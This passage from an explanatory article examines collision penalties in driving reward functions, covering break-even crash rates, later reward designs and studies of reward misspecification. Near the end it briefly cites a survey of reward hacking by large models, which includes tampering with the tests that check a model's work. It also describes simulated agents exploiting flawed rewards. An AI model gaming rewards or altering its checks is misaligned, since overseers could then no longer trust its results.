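| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | 1.02 |

CARLA is a widely used driving simulator. Its original reward added 1 per metre of progress and subtracted about 2 for a crash that wrecked the car and left it in the wrong lane, so about two metres of driving offset such a crash. In seven of the nine papers, crashing halfway through a drive scored higher than staying parked. One of the seven was about a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to road safety standards.

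The strictest reward was the one for driving through a crowd. The car loses 1 per second, a little more each time it accelerates or brakes, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) if it hits something at v metres per second. A 40-metre trip takes about 30 seconds, and waiting out the 120-second time limit costs 120. (The published appendix gives the crash a return of −515.71, but the formula and the final result both correspond to about −2,342.)

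Knox and colleagues compared this with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk 16–17-year-old drivers in the US, made by multiplying the age group's crash rate by 37. Under the strictest reward, a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers scores as well as a parked one.

The exact factor depends on several assumptions. The crash figures for human drivers include only crashes reported to the police, so they leave out minor bumps. The time limit also matters, because a parked car loses reward while it waits. Halving the 120-second limit raises the break-even distance for the crowd task to 3.2 km, and doubling it lowers the distance to 0.42 km, but neither change brings the reward close to human standards.

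Most of the papers also discounted future rewards in training, but the audit does not include this discounting. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash 30 seconds away has 5% of its full weight. Rewards in the crowd task were not discounted, so this does not affect the main comparison.

### Lenient penalties and early learning

Knox and colleagues consider a defence of low penalties. An untrained car crashes constantly, so if the penalty for collisions is as large as it should be, staying parked is its best option. The agent may learn this correctly and never get the practice it needs to become a safe driver. Something similar probably happened to the Ant-Circle robots that earned no reward at a cost weight of 5.

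*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) provides some support from a racing game. Agents with a penalty weight of 50 for leaving the road finished 94% of their runs and never ran out of time. At a weight of 100, they finished 26% and ran out of time in 52%. The success rate at the higher weight had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points across the five seeds, so some agents may have learned well despite the penalty.

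Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the collision weight gradually during training. If driving earns 1 per kilometre, driving is worthwhile for a car that crashes every kilometre only if the penalty is below 1, but for a car that crashes every 1,000 km the penalty can be almost 1,000. A penalty low enough to keep an unskilled policy driving is therefore far too low for a competent one. The weight should end at its true value, which is part of the task definition and should not depend on how well the agent drives.

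They suggest finding that value by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of driving is worth $1, the break-even rate for fatal accidents is one death per 11.6 million km.

The reply is plausible, but Knox and colleagues leave testing it to future work. Dual ascent raises λ fastest when the agent crashes most, usually early in training, so it would not automatically provide the gradual increase they have in mind.

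### Rewards since the audit

Later papers show little sign of a general change in practice. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving papers they reviewed added up the reward terms without prioritizing any. Others used hand-tuned weights. The only method they found for checking a reward function was the set of manual tests by Knox and colleagues. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) still describes driving rewards as generally hand-crafted from expert intuition.

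Several newer rewards pay a lump sum for reaching the goal. If success earns S, a collision ends the trip at a cost of P and a parked car scores 0, driving beats parking as long as the share of trips ending in a collision is below S/(S + P). The table applies this to four papers, leaving out their smaller rewards for things like progress and comfort:

| Source | Success | Collision | Break-even share of trips with a collision |
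|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 | −0.75 | 57% |
| *Balancing Progress and Safety* | 50 | −25 to −50 | 50% to 67% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* | 25 | −10 or −15 | 63% to 71% |
| *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation* | 0.5 | −3.5 | 12.5% |

*Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the strictest weights of the four papers, but driving still breaks even under them with a collision on one trip in eight. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets a higher penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist than for hitting a vehicle. Its method is safe reinforcement learning, so something besides the reward may discourage collisions. Four papers are too few to show what is typical. Readers have to calculate these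 rates from the weights, but could read them directly from an explicit cost limit.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem that Knox and colleagues identified. If an obstacle blocks the road and the car loses reward for every second it waits, waiting eventually loses more reward than crashing. In the roundabout reward from the audit, the car loses 1 for each second of waiting and 11 for a crash, so it loses less by crashing if the obstacle stays for more than 11 seconds.

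The researchers' new reward penalizes getting dangerously close to other vehicles but not running out of time. In the lightest traffic they tested, agents collided in 19.6% of runs, down from 42.5% with a reward for progress and obeying traffic rules. In the densest traffic, collisions fell from 61.9% to 38.8%. However, the penalty for a crash stayed low relative to the reward for a successful trip, and the researchers set the overall weight on these final outcomes by trial and error.

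All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had also chosen their rewards by trial and error. Language models can now do this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, and revises the function based on the results. Most of these functions are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients.

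High scores did not guarantee acceptable behaviour. In one simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers also rated humanoid robots that had learned to walk or crawl, and thought all nine policies that reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward looked unnatural.

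### Break-even rates and actual collision rates

A car trained with a low collision penalty may still crash less often than the break-even rate. If it can avoid a collision without losing progress, any penalty above zero makes avoiding it the better choice. The size of the penalty matters when safety and progress conflict, for example when the car could save time by overtaking before a blind bend.

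The agents trained by Cornelisse and colleagues reached their goals 99.8% of the time in new scenes, with a collision rate of 0.44%. Under the reward, driving would break even with staying parked at a collision rate of 57%. Collisions didn't end the trip in training, so a car that hit something and then reached its goal scored 0.25, more than a parked car. The learned collision rate is far below the break-even rate, but the agents are not close to being as safe as human drivers. The scenes last about nine seconds, and if each trip covers 100 metres, the agents have roughly one collision every 23 km.

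In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars with a reward modelled on that of Gigaflow, an earlier system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Their cars receive 0.25 per waypoint, with waypoints about five seconds apart, which is 3.6 per kilometre at 50 km/h. The collision penalty is at most 2.4. Ignoring the smaller reward terms, the waypoint rewards from only about 0.7 km of driving offset even the maximum penalty.

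None of these studies measured accidents on public roads. The audit examines how reward functions rank outcomes, and the experiments measure how agents behave in simulated traffic. A deployed vehicle may use a different training method and have separate safety systems that override its decisions, so its accident rate cannot be inferred from published reward functions.

### When the terms are right but the weights are wrong

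Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when agents become better at maximizing a flawed reward. They trained agents on a proxy reward and evaluated them on a "true" reward representing what the designer wanted. In four of their nine cases the error was misweighting, meaning both rewards contained the same terms but weighted them differently. In the others, the proxy measured something different or covered only part of the problem.

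The four environments were highway traffic, COVID-19 public health policy, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. The researchers made the agents more capable mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Error in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Sharp change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalty for acceleration too low | misweighting | no | no |
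| Traffic | penalty for lane changes too low | misweighting | yes | yes |
| COVID-19 | penalty for health costs too low | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | average speed instead of commute time | different measure | yes | yes |
| COVID-19 | political cost left out | different measure | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting | different measure | no | no |
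| Insulin | health risk instead of cost | different measure | yes | no |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | limited scope | yes | yes |

Only one of the four sharp changes came from misweighting. The clearest of the four came from replacing commute time with average speed. Small networks let cars from a slip road merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the merging cars completely. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway, but the people stuck on the slip road had much longer commutes.

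Misweighting may be more harmful than the count suggests. When Pan and colleagues trained the misweighted Riverraid agent for longer instead of enlarging its network, the true reward first rose and then fell. They also labelled some of the traffic policies acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. With misweighted proxies, 7 of 10 policies were problematic on the merging road and 9 of 12 at a bottleneck. Leaving out political cost, which they classify as a different kind of error, amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

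For an optimal policy, the harm from misweighting has a limit. Suppose the true score is R − λC but the designer trains on R − λ′C, with λ′ too low. Let the policy that is best for the true score have return R and cost C, and let the one that is best for the proxy have R′ and C′. Because the second policy scores at least as well on the proxy,

R′ − λ′C′ ≥ R − λ′C

and rearranging gives

(R − λC) − (R′ − λC′) ≤ (λ − λ′)(C′ − C)

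The loss in true score is therefore at most the error in the weight times the extra hazard cost. This limit does not apply if the proxy measures the wrong thing, and it can be very large if the weight is wrong by a factor of hundreds. For example, if the reward is 1 per kilometre and the collision penalty is set to 100 when it should be 24,800, each extra collision can lower the true score by up to 24,700 units.

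The sharp changes in these experiments occurred as the agents became more capable while the weights stayed fixed, unlike the jumps that occur when a designer raises λ. A larger network can discover a policy that smaller networks failed to learn, even though that policy always scored higher on the proxy. A weight that seems safe with one agent may therefore produce worse behaviour with a more capable one.

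Later work has concentrated on other kinds of error. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) classify failures by what a model exploits. The failures range from exploiting a preference for long answers to tampering with the tests that check the model's work. The categories do not separate wrong weights from missing or badly measured terms, so they don't show how often wrong weights cause the failures.

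The self-driving experiment by Sisask and colleagues includes a failure that no weight could fix. Their cars lost reward for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so some cars swerved into the oncoming lane and drove round it without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic light violations that the researchers inspected. The penalty was already at the highest value used in training, and raising it would only have increased the incentive to go round the line.
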